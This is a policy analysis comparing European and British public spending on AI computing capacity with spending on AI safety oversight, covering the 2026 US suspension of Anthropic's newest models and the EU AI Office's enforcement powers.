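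Sovereignty arguments seem to have made the delay easier to defend but not to have affected which rules were delayed. France and Germany could present it in Berlin as a step towards independence, although Sweden and Czechia had wanted it too. Judging by their record, the French and German governments seem to have been responding more to complaints from business than to a settled view of where AI is dangerous. In 2023 they sided with Mistral and Aleph Alpha and wanted the law to cover applications instead of models. Two years later, when companies across European industry were complaining about the rules on applications, the two governments asked the EU to postpone those rules.

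## How much European public money goes to capacity, and how much to safety?

The EU has set aside about €1 billion for the first phase of seven AI gigafactories (very large computing centres). That is roughly 20 times what it has put into the AI Office and outside safety evaluations. The ratio rises to about 90 if the EU also pays for the second phase as planned, and into the thousands if one includes all the private money politicians have announced. The omnibus left the AI Office's budget open.

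### From €200 billion to €1 billion

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen launched the InvestAI initiative in Paris in February 2025. It aimed to mobilise €200 billion, including a €20 billion fund for gigafactories, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025). About €150 billion of the total was a pledge from the EU AI Champions Initiative, the coalition behind the "Stop the Clock" letter. Ten months later, would-be builders had expressed interest in gigafactories worth more than €230 billion, according to Agence Europe's *Commission joins forces with EIB to make first artificial intelligence gigafactories reality*, though expressing interest did not commit them to spending anything.

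The call for tenders that opened on 30 July 2026 is much smaller. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reports that the EU and national governments would pay about €10 billion and private investors about €20 billion. The detailed terms are in EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). (EuroHPC JU is a partnership of the EU and participating countries that buys supercomputers.)

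| | Four medium sites | Three large sites | EU total |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU money per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| EU money per site, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million | Up to €4 billion |
| Minimum computing power per site, first phase | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| Minimum computing power per site, after second phase | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 600,000 |

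National governments must at least match the EU's contribution. Only the first €1 billion comes from the current EU budget, and the other €4 billion depends on the budget for 2028–34.

The EU has not spent the first €1 billion either. It will buy computing time from the gigafactories instead of giving them grants, and will pay over five years once a site opens, which can be 18 months after the contract. EuroHPC JU expects to select the winners in early 2027 (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026), so some payments may not start until the second half of 2028. National money is even less certain. In November 2026, EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for the medium sites to February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures and commit funds.

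The first phase of the plan alone would add almost twice the computing power that RAND counted in Europe at the start of 2026. US technology companies still spend about 20 times as much money, according to The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories*. If critics object to the ratio of computing to safety spending, advocates of sovereignty can reasonably reply that Europe spends too little on both, and that moving money from computing to safety would leave it even more dependent on the companies it wants to regulate.

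### Other plans for capacity

The Commission's technological sovereignty package of June 2026 added little money. Le Maistre (2026), in *EC bigs up its tech sovereignty ‘package’*, found "no sign of any capital commitments". The package's best-known part, the Cloud and AI Development Act, is a proposed law, not a spending programme. When the Commission first announced the Act in April 2025, it wanted to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, partly by making permits easier to get.

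In its Apply AI strategy of October 2025, the European Commission promised about €1 billion, mostly from existing programmes, to help industry and public services use AI. OpenEuroLLM, a group of universities, companies and computing centres, is building open language models for European languages with a budget of about €37 million, of which the EU pays about €21 million. The EU's share is less than half of the AI Office's initial funding, so not every capacity project receives far more than safety does, and the expensive ones are mostly for hardware.

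The proposed European Competitiveness Fund could change the totals far more. In July 2025, the Commission proposed about €409 billion for 2028–34, including the research programme Horizon Europe. Just over €51 billion of that would go to digital technology, which covers much more than AI. Member states and Parliament decide the final amounts.

The most ambitious plan comes from outside government. In February 2025, a group led by the economist Francesca Bria proposed spending about €300 billion over ten years on EuroStack, a European alternative at every level of digital technology, from chips and networks to cloud services and AI. That is €30 billion a year, as much as the entire gigafactory plan. The argument for spending so much is that independence at one level may be worth little without the others. The gigafactories, for example, will need American chips, and the Commission has signed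 letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to supply them.

### What the EU spends on safety

In early 2024, Euronews reported that the Commission had not planned additional funding for the AI Office in the 2021–27 budget, although it expected the Office to need about 100 staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* puts the Office's funding at €46.5 million, citing figures from the think tank CFG.

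About half a year before the duties on general-purpose models took effect, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted around 85 staff at the Office, with only about 30 working on the AI Act. He wanted more than 200. By mid-2026 the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit (Stan counted 36 in August), according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Many of the others do not work on safety. The European Commission lists units for innovation and for "Excellence in AI and Robotics" among the Office's six, so counting the Office's whole budget as safety spending overstates safety spending.

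In 2025 the Office also prepared a €9.08 million tender for outside help in assessing the risks of general-purpose models, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The winners hold workshops on how harm could happen and develop tests for it. The post *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding* lists €1.8 million for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, €2 million for cyber offence and €1.8 million for loss of control. The EU will pay at least 55 times as much towards its smallest gigafactory as it offered for outside work on loss of control.

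The first of these contracts went to a group led by FAR.AI, a non-profit based in California. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* says the group will supply the Office with threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models. Another member, the American organisation SecureBio (2026), already had a contract for similar tests with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The EU insists on European control of its gigafactories but gets some of its most sensitive safety expertise from American organisations. That's sensible if the best evaluators are American, but it means the regulator depends on foreign expertise when it judges foreign companies.

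The AI Office may gain more staff. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 enforcement posts over 2027, for technical specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. The first contracts last one year. The Commission may cancel or delay the recruitment, depending on the 2027 and 2028–34 budgets.

### About 20 to 1, with a very wide margin

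| Programme | Amount | Period | Status in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvestAI | €200 billion, mostly private | From 2025 | Announced | European Commission |
| Gigafactories, first phase | €1 billion from the EU, at least matched by states | Five years from opening | EU money set aside, not spent | EuroHPC JU |
| Gigafactories, second phase | Up to €4 billion from the EU, at least matched by states | After 2027 | Depends on next EU budget | EuroHPC JU |
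| Private money for gigafactories | About €20 billion | Not fixed | Expected | Stan |
| Apply AI | About €1 billion | From October 2025 | Announced | The strategy itself |
| OpenEuroLLM | About €37 million, including €21 million from the EU | Three years from 2025 | Committed | The project itself |
| Competitiveness Fund, digital part | Just over €51 billion | 2028–34 | Proposed | The Commission's proposal |
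| EuroStack | About €300 billion | Ten years | Proposed by outsiders | Bria's group |
| AI Office | €46.5 million | Initial funding | Committed | Transformer |
| Help with safety evaluations | €9.08 million | From 2025 | At least one contract awarded | Future of Life Institute |

The AI Office's funding and the evaluation tender add up to €55.6 million. The ratio then depends almost entirely on what counts as capacity:

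| Money counted as capacity | Amount | For each euro of safety |
|---|---|---|
| EU money for the first phase of the gigafactories | €1 billion | €18 |
| EU money for both phases | €5 billion | €90 |
| All public and private money for the gigafactories | €30 billion | €540 |
| InvestAI | €200 billion | €3,600 |

The first row is the fairest because it compares only EU money and leaves out sums that may never arrive. It still compares different periods, but a yearly estimate gives a similar result. The EU would pay about €200 million a year for the first phase. Assuming that each of 40 safety staff costs €150,000 a year with overheads and that the tender lasts three years, safety costs about €9 million a year, a ratio of 22 to 1.

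Neither estimate includes safety research under Horizon Europe, which funds work on trustworthy AI. Only some of that work, such as making models more reliable, is relevant to frontier safety. Counting this research would lower the ratio. Both estimates also leave out what national governments spend on safety.

Computing capacity costs more to build than safety evaluation, so a ratio of 20 to 1 doesn't mean the EU considers capacity 20 times as important. A computing centre needs land, electricity and tens of thousands of chips, while an evaluation team mainly needs skilled people and access to a model. Regulated companies also pay for much of the safety testing themselves, but no law requires them to build data centres in Europe.

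It is more useful to compare what each side has with what it needs. The chairs of the code wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit. At the same assumed cost per person, adding 60 would take €9 million a year, less than a twentieth of the first-phase payments to gigafactories, so the EU could easily afford both.

The Office also faces obstacles besides money. Transformer reports that it advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while the best-paid engineers at AI companies earn millions. Recruitment takes months, staff must be EU citizens, and there is pressure to balance nationalities. In 2025 the Office planned to add 35 people to its staff of about 125 by the end of the year, but it seems to have fallen short, since the figure the following year was still "more than 140". A bigger budget would not remove the citizenship requirement, and the EU's rigid pay scales would limit how far the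 Office could raise salaries.

This is weak evidence that spending on capacity crowds out spending on safety. Safety staff and spending have grown alongside capacity, although from a very low base, and the Office's shortfall is so small that the gigafactories are very unlikely to be the cause. But capacity and safety do share some funding. According to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, the evaluation tender is funded by the Digital Europe Programme, which also helps fund EuroHPC JU. The next EU budget will be a better test, because both the second phase of the gigafactories and the new enforcement posts depend on it. If governments provide the €4 billion but not the salaries for those posts, the case for crowding out will be much stronger.

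### Do the gigafactories have to be safe?

The EU could promote both capacity and safety by requiring companies that receive public money to meet safety conditions. The gigafactory tender does this only to a limited extent.

Bidders must run their gigafactory in line with the AI Act. This condition adds no new safety obligation, since they would have to obey the law anyway. The Act's duties on frontier models apply to the developers of those models rather than to companies that rent out the chips.

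Between 40% and 50% of the computing time that governments initially buy must come as ready-made AI services. These include guardrails, which are filters that block harmful output, and tools for checking compliance with the Act. They help a town council or small company use an existing model safely, but do little about a dangerous model that someone else trains in the same building.

Gigafactories must protect their sites and data from intruders, and follow EU cybersecurity standards when they handle sensitive work. This could make it easier for a European developer to meet the cybersecurity duty in Article 55, though the tender's security requirements are mainly meant to keep out foreign governments.

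Operators must screen everyone who asks for access, including customers of American cloud companies that rent part of a site. A public body must approve access by non-EU organisations that could threaten the EU's security or strategic interests. A safety regulator would want a similar system to learn who is training a very large model, but this screening is based on where the customer comes from rather than how dangerous the model might be.

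The scoring reflects the same priorities. In the first part of the evaluation, a bid can earn up to 12 points out of 100 for added value to the EU, which mostly means strategic autonomy and technological sovereignty. It can earn up to 6 for service quality, which includes cybersecurity and trustworthiness, and up to 4 for environmental sustainability. Frontier safety has no criterion of its own.

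The sovereignty conditions have gaps too. In late 2025, Commissioner Virkkunen said that the majority owners of gigafactories should be European. The tender requires European control of the company that coordinates each project, but that company can be just one of several shareholders. Large customers such as American cloud providers can also be exempt from all the sovereignty rules except the screening for the capacity they rent. EuroHPC JU accepts this because such customers can help a site cover its costs early on.

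### The AI Now Institute's criticism

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, warned in 2024 that Europe was spending on AI without a clear idea of the public interest. It thought this made it more likely that governments would spend incoherently, that the companies that already dominate AI would benefit most, or that money would move towards surveillance and other coercive technologies.

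The gigafactories give the second prediction some support. The EU will pay no more than 17% of a site's spending on computing equipment, so the builders must spend at least €5.9 billion on it to receive the full €1 billion in the first phase. Much of that will go to American chip makers. The tender encourages European chips in the second phase but does not require them. It is firmer about software, and sites are expected to use European cloud and AI software within four years of opening.

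AI Now also doubted that many European companies would use so much computing power for training. It found that European start-ups were moving from training large models to building products on other companies' models. Aleph Alpha announced such a change in 2024. If others follow, gigafactories may mostly run existing models, some of them American. That would be useful, but it would not give Europe its own frontier developer.

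The third prediction has less support. The tender allows military-related research and calls for extra security at sites that host it, but this is not the same as funding surveillance.

AI Now also pointed out that European companies that cannot compete on size sell trust, control and compliance with EU law instead. They therefore benefit from strict rules, but also from regulators interpreting those rules in ways that favour European products. Public investment could strengthen both interests. A gigafactory that sells compliance tools loses customers if the AI Act is repealed, but its operators also want developers to rent as many chips as possible.

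### Has sovereignty eclipsed safety in Britain?

Unlike the EU, the United Kingdom started with a well-funded safety institute and no law like the AI Act. The institute began in 2023 with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Transformer. It can pay above normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. At least two AI Office employees moved to the institute in 2025.

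In February 2025, the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. That summer it announced a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to support British AI companies. MLex's *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern* reports that sovereignty has overtaken safety as the government's stated main concern about AI.

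The institute's record since it was renamed suggests that ministers' language changed more than its work on frontier models did. Voss put its staff at over 150 in late 2024. By August 2025, six months after the renaming, it had around 250, about 90 of them technical. In July 2025 it also launched a £15 million fund with partners for research on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. These figures suggest that the safety programme was growing, but they do not show whether its budget has kept pace since.

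Renaming the institute did narrow its work, at the expense of the concerns that matter most to digital rights groups. Catastrophic risk fitted easily under "security". The EU's code of practice had narrowed in the same way when discrimination came off its compulsory list.

The Sovereign AI Unit's maximum funding is five times the institute's initial £100 million, so Britain's imbalance is smaller than the EU's on this rough measure. But the British institute has no legal power to demand access to a model or fine a company, and a minister who lost interest in safety could shrink it without changing any law. The AI Office has less money and more trouble hiring, but the Commission could not drop the duties the office enforces without the agreement of Parliament and the Council.

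## What did the US suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 change?

On 12 June 2026, the US government barred all foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the two newest models from the American developer Anthropic. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. European politicians from the Greens to the far right responded by demanding AI that the US government could not switch off. Few said anything about safety rules, and those who did drew opposite conclusions.

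### The directive and the return of access

Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days earlier. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for the general public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for finding and fixing security flaws in software.

The directive, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, was an export control, a legal restriction on giving a technology to foreigners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to respond (Key, 2026, *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*). The company could not reliably check its users' nationality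 in real time, so it cut off Americans too, but its older models stayed available.

The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws. That may be right, but most of what is publicly known about the evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted the suspension lifted. *Trump's Anthropic shutdown just made the case for non-American AI* (Hart, 2026) mentions a second reported reason, that the White House believed a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

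Access came back in stages. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to widen access to Mythos 5, including to foreign partners. Access to both models has been restored, according to a notice added on 1 July, but the notice doesn't specify who has access.

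In return, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It promised US agencies earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them, and computing power. Anthropic names American agencies and companies in its account of these talks, but no European regulator. Europeans therefore got a model whose safeguards Anthropic had renegotiated with the US government.

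Observers disagree about whether the order was aimed at foreigners. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) finds it plausible that the government used export controls to take Fable 5 off the market for everyone. Consistent with this, Bove cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) sees the order as part of the American contest with China, meant to stop Chinese developers from training their models on the answers of better American ones. This would explain a rule based on nationality, but the bypass Anthropic describes is unrelated to copying a model.

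### Fair treatment or European models?

On 14 June, the European Commission warned that US export controls on Anthropic should not discriminate, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, also said that powerful new models create serious cybersecurity risks that need attention, according to 凤凰网's *欧盟评估美国AI出口管制，要求不歧视伙伴* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. The next day, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and asked for cooperation on such models, as Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reports. She added that the episode showed the need for technological sovereignty.

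The complaint about discrimination has limited force. If the US government had ordered Anthropic to withdraw both models entirely, it would have treated everyone equally, and Europeans would still have lost access. The complaint applies better to the four days after 26 June, when American organisations had Mythos 5 back and European ones were still waiting.

Most politicians called for more European capacity. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) includes many of their reactions, and Hart cites a Le Monde report of alarm across French politics.

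| Politician | Party | Reaction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabriel Attal, France | Renaissance (centre) | Called the shutdown the start of "the AI war" | Hart |
| Bruno Retailleau, France | The Republicans (right) | Said a nation that depends on others for technology can be unplugged overnight | Nolan |
| Jordan Bardella, France | National Rally (far right) | Called for AI sovereignty | AI Frontiers |
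| Geert Wilders, Netherlands | Party for Freedom (far right) | Called for AI sovereignty | AI Frontiers |
| Aura Salla, Finland | National Coalition (centre-right) | Said Europe cannot build on access that a foreign government can switch off | Nolan |
| Sergey Lagodinsky, Germany | Greens | Proposed pooling computing power with countries such as Canada and the UK | Nolan |
| Kanishka Narayan, United Kingdom | Labour | Said Britain must develop its own AI capacity | Hart |

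The demand for sovereignty has such broad support partly because it commits people to so little. Wilders and Lagodinsky can both want sovereignty without agreeing on what to build, who should pay or which rules should apply. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, questioned whether Europe should join an all-out race. She told Nolan that the fear of falling behind "plays into the hands" of the companies developing AI, and suggested smaller models that need less electricity.

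The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, made the most detailed demands. It wanted public buyers to prefer European products, large companies to buy more of them, and governments to reserve part of Europe's public computing power for frontier research. It also hoped to recruit foreign engineers whom the restrictions had shut out of their own employers' models. The council called the suspension the first real use of the "kill switch" against frontier models and gave earlier examples from other software. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court has lost access to American digital services because of US sanctions.

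AI Frontiers thought the immediate harm was small because other American models were nearly as good for most tasks and European governments had not yet built Anthropic's models deeply into their services. Three days was also too short a time for anyone to come to rely much on a product. The main exception was cyberdefence, where Europe was already behind because the EU had gained access to Mythos about two months after American organisations did.

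### Austria's invitation to Anthropic

Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, proposed in a letter to Virkkunen that the EU bring Anthropic to Europe, offering legal certainty, market access, capital and "a set of values that suit this company". He did not say how this could happen, according to The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026).

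The worry that software could be switched off from abroad and the idea of bringing Anthropic to Europe both predated the directive. In a speech to Austria's upper house, Pröll (2026) had asked who would protect citizens if someone far from Vienna switched off the software that calculates their taxes and pays their pensions. DW's *AI* (2026) reported in March that a German Social Democrat wanted to bring Anthropic to Europe after the Trump administration cancelled the company's government contracts.

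Moving Anthropic's headquarters might not put the models beyond American control. The company's technology, much of its staff and most of its computing power would still be in the United States or come from there. The French council warned that even keeping data and computers in France would not stop Washington from cutting off an American service. The move would also be very expensive. According to AI Frontiers, Anthropic agreed in May to rent computing capacity from a competitor, xAI, for $1.25 billion a month. Each month's rent is slightly more than the EU's total planned spending on the first phase of its gigafactories.

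If Anthropic moved its main offices to Vienna, as proposed, the AI Office could inspect them, which would help safety regulation. But Anthropic would also become by far the largest European champion, with the lobbying power that brings. Anthropic currently says it wants strong regulation, so that power might not be a problem at first, but it would be if the company changed its mind.

### Did Britain put safety before capacity?

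Nolan reports that Tom Tugendhat, a Conservative MP and former security minister, criticised Britain's approach to regulation for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI.

Britain's experience gives this argument some support. The AI Security Institute had tested both models before their release, but Britain still lost access along with everyone else. Being able to test another country's model does not give a country the right to use it, whereas a comparable British model would have kept running.

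But Britain had no law like the AI Act to relax, and safety work was not using up the money. In the House of Lords on 16 June, a minister said the government was investing £1.6 billion in sovereign AI, including £1.1 billion for hardware, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The total is 16 times the institute's initial funding. The minister presented the institute's early access and the spending on sovereignty as parts of the same answer. Few other organisations had seen the models before release, so the institute had given Britain access that most of Europe lacked.

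### The *Europe 2031* scenario

The day before the directive, a group of European researchers and investors published the report *Europe 2031*. In its scenario, as Key describes it, demand for AI outgrows the computing power available to run it, and a country's access to the best models depends on its relationship with the United States. Britain gets top-tier access through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, while most European countries end up in the second tier.

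The authors argue that Europe's current efforts are far too small to prevent this. Europe would need leverage, such as control of a part of the AI supply chain that American companies cannot do without, and they think only a coalition of middle powers could keep enough leverage. One of them, the investor Judith Dada, told Key that people cannot imagine AI curing cancer while Europeans cannot afford or access it, but that "It can absolutely be us."

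The paper predicted a cut-off caused by a shortage of computing power, but the US government acted over a security concern. It also did not sort allies into tiers, and being in Five Eyes did not help Britain. The episode is therefore good evidence that Washington can cut Europe off, but weaker evidence that a permanent ranking of allies is coming.

AI Frontiers gives a reason to expect short interruptions instead. On 19 June it predicted that the two sides would reach an agreement, partly because the order shut foreign employees out of the models they were helping to develop. The government lifted the controls eleven days later. The commentary agrees with *Europe 2031* that leverage is needed but is less pessimistic about how much already exists, because the Netherlands is essential to the chip supply chain and American developers want European revenue. It also suggests that middle powers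 align how they evaluate models and monitor incidents, which would make their coalition useful for safety as well as access.

### A safety measure that felt like a loss

Advocates of safety rules want governments to be able to stop the release of a dangerous model. The US government used this kind of power in June 2026 when it suspended Anthropic's models, and Europeans experienced it as an attack on their independence. Shakeel Hashim, the editor of the AI news site Transformer, said the administration had "effectively established a licensing regime", which safety advocates had hoped for, but he objected that the system was arbitrary and acted only after a release. Anthropic also said that governments should be able to block unsafe models, through a transparent and fair legal process based on technical facts.

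The suspension is also awkward for advocates of sovereignty. If the Commission had found a serious flaw in Fable 5's safeguards and used its power under the AI Act to order the model off the EU market, European companies would have lost the same model, while their American competitors could have kept using it. People who objected in June because Washington decided alone and gave no reasons could support such an order, but those who objected to losing a useful tool would probably oppose it regardless of who issued it.

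Only a few people said which of these they meant. Salla came closest to accepting the loss. According to AI Frontiers, she said "Europe is better off without these models" because of their cybersecurity risks and weak safeguards. She also wanted Europe to stop relying on access that Washington controls, so for her the two aims supported each other. AI Frontiers disagreed about the models, arguing that defenders need them to find flaws before attackers do, but it urged governments to enforce the AI Act and build up their capacity to test models.

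The French council drew nearly the opposite lesson. It described renewed concern about catastrophic risk as part of a strategy, begun by large technology companies, to keep the most advanced AI in a few hands. It argued that distrust of open-weight models helps those companies and makes independent audits harder. This is the clearest case in the June debate of a sovereignty argument being used against the reasoning behind frontier safety rules.

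The council has a point about access. Anthropic had decided on its own to limit Mythos to selected partners, citing danger. But in June the company argued that the government had exaggerated the risk, which would be a strange argument for a company that profits from alarm. A claim that serves a company's interests can also be true. The council wanted more opportunities in France to evaluate frontier models as well as design them, so it did not oppose testing.

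### What changed after June

Comparing Europe before and after the directive, which came without warning, shows more clearly what Europeans learned about the United States than how the shock changed European policy. Politicians had warned of a possible cut-off before June, but the directive showed that Washington was willing to impose one on its allies within hours. That makes a similar order for other AI models more believable, but it is weaker evidence that cloud services would be cut off. Even the French council still thinks a large or lasting suspension of ordinary digital services is unlikely.

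Parliament and the Council approved the AI omnibus while the controls were in force, and left the duties on frontier models unchanged. This is only weak evidence that the suspension had no effect on safety policy, since negotiators had settled the text beforehand.

Most policies to increase capacity came too early to be a response to the suspension. The Commission had proposed its sovereignty package on 3 June, and the British minister was listing existing plans. The gigafactory tender opened on 30 July, but the project already existed in mid-June, when AI Frontiers complained that the EU had scaled it down. The suspension's effect is clearer in new demands. In July, a House of Commons committee called for an overall plan for technological sovereignty, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026), which also cites the American restrictions.

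Every European country lost access at the same moment, so none can serve as a comparison for measuring the suspension's effect. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* reports that the United States also blocked or delayed foreign access to OpenAI's latest model, and French politicians were preparing for a presidential election. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen backed slowing frontier AI in September, after three months of other news.

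The most worrying change for safety work came in Britain. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic left the AI Security Institute out of its pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1 in September, reportedly for the first time. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, also reports that the company declined to submit its latest model. The institute, unlike the AI Office, could not insist on testing it. Ten weeks earlier, Anthropic had promised American agencies more access before release. No public evidence connects its decision in Britain to the June directive, though it may have come to see foreign testers as a complication.

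## Can Europe enforce safety rules on companies it depends on?

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to order a developer to let it test a model, which Britain's AI Security Institute cannot do. The Office began by asking companies for information. The EU's cybersecurity agency gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in September, but through negotiation. Europe can probably enforce its safety rules against any single American developer whose customers can switch to another provider, but it cannot use those rules to make a developer offer Europeans its best models.

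### The powers

| Power | What it allows | When the Commission can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | To check compliance |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model, with access to its source code if necessary | If the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| Measures (Article 93) | Order safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | If a provider breaks the rules or a model poses a serious systemic risk |
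| Fines (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | For deliberate or negligent breaches |

The European Commission's *Article 101* page shows that giving a misleading answer or refusing access can bring the same maximum fine as breaking a safety duty. The Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) makes the testing power broader than the Act's wording suggests. It lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, access to the computers it runs on, and everything the developer's own employees can see. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of what the testers do, so the company can't learn what they are looking for. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings,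 if it has initial evidence of a breach and sees a risk of serious damage.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as the AI Office's preferred tool. Christoph (2026) points out in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that if a company offers to fix a systemic risk during these talks, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

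### The people and the first requests

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 145 employees in July 2026, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. Pisonero Hernández reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen had earlier told Parliament that most of the safety staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That would mean at least 20 technical specialists for all the world's frontier developers. Christoph cites a Pour Demain report that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

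The Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped write the code of practice. The Commission can appoint panel members directly to evaluate a model. But it must consider whether an evaluator has worked under contract for any developer in the previous year, and many of the best evaluators probably have.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients, most of them companies not already in informal talks with the Office. Choosing these recipients makes sense as a way to learn about unfamiliar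 companies, but it also meant that the leading American developers could face less formal scrutiny than their smaller competitors.

### Whose threats are believable?

The Commission can close a market of about 450 million people to a developer. The developer can delay a release or withhold it from Europe. The US government can impose tariffs or cut off access, as it did in June. Carrying out any of these threats would also hurt the side that made it, so none is believable in every case.

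A high maximum fine achieves little if companies doubt that the Commission will impose it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has worldwide revenue of €40 billion, that obeying a safety duty costs it €20 million a year, and that the largest possible fine is €1.2 billion. If the developer sees a one-in-twenty chance of that fine, breaking the rule has an expected cost of €60 million, so it is cheaper to obey. At one in a hundred, the expected cost falls to €12 million, and a company that cared only about money would break the rule.

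Leaving the EU would cost this developer €8 billion a year in sales, so a threat to leave over a €20 million duty is not credible. If a new model would raise European sales by a tenth, delaying it there for a month would cost only about €67 million, and less if customers just buy it later. Keeping a model out of Europe costs almost nothing if the developer offers it to only a few hundred organisations anyway. Threats to withhold a model are therefore most credible for the restricted and most dangerous models, which a safety regulator most wants to test.

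An order to withdraw a model makes sense for the Commission only if the harm it prevents is greater than the loss to European users plus the likely cost of American retaliation. The loss is small when customers can switch to a similar model, so the Commission can credibly threaten one developer but not all the American developers together. A rule that they all break would therefore be very hard to enforce. Withdrawal also prevents less harm than it seems to, because a criminal outside Europe could still use the model to attack European hospitals.

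| Threat | More believable when | Less believable when |
|---|---|---|
| Commission fines a company | The duty is clear and the evidence would survive in court | The law leaves room for argument |
| Commission withdraws a model | Users have good alternatives | Essential services rely on the model |
| Company withholds a model | It has few European customers for it | Competitors would take those customers |
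| Washington uses tariffs | It only has to keep existing ones | New tariffs would hurt American importers |
| Washington cuts off access | It sees a security risk and few customers are affected | American developers would lose a lot of revenue |

### What Washington has threatened

In November 2025, Howard Lutnick threatened to keep US tariffs on steel and aluminium unless the EU weakened its digital rules. The threat was fairly believable because Washington could carry it out without taking any new action.

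Donald Trump's threat in July 2026 was angrier but less specific. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the EU's digital markets law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". The quoted remarks include no tariff rate or deadline. Both threats came from disputes over digital markets or online content, so they are only indirect evidence of how Washington would respond to a fine for breaking AI safety rules.

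That response could be milder. According to Soares, some US lawmakers want developers to be able to shut down their own models in an emergency, which would make it awkward for the US government to punish Europe for acting on the same fear. The government also has no reason to defend every developer equally. It cancelled Anthropic's government contracts only months before barring foreigners from using the company's models.

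The threats have not stopped the Commission from enforcing its digital laws. Fortune (2026) reports that in the week before the AI Office gained its powers, the EU fined large technology companies billions of euros. The AI Office sent its first requests for information a month later. But such a request is the least risky step available and gives Washington little to retaliate against, so it doesn't show that the Commission would risk a trade war over a frontier model.

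### How the EU got access to Mythos 5

On 10 September 2026, the Commission confirmed that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5. The reported wait is either three months or five, depending on the starting event.

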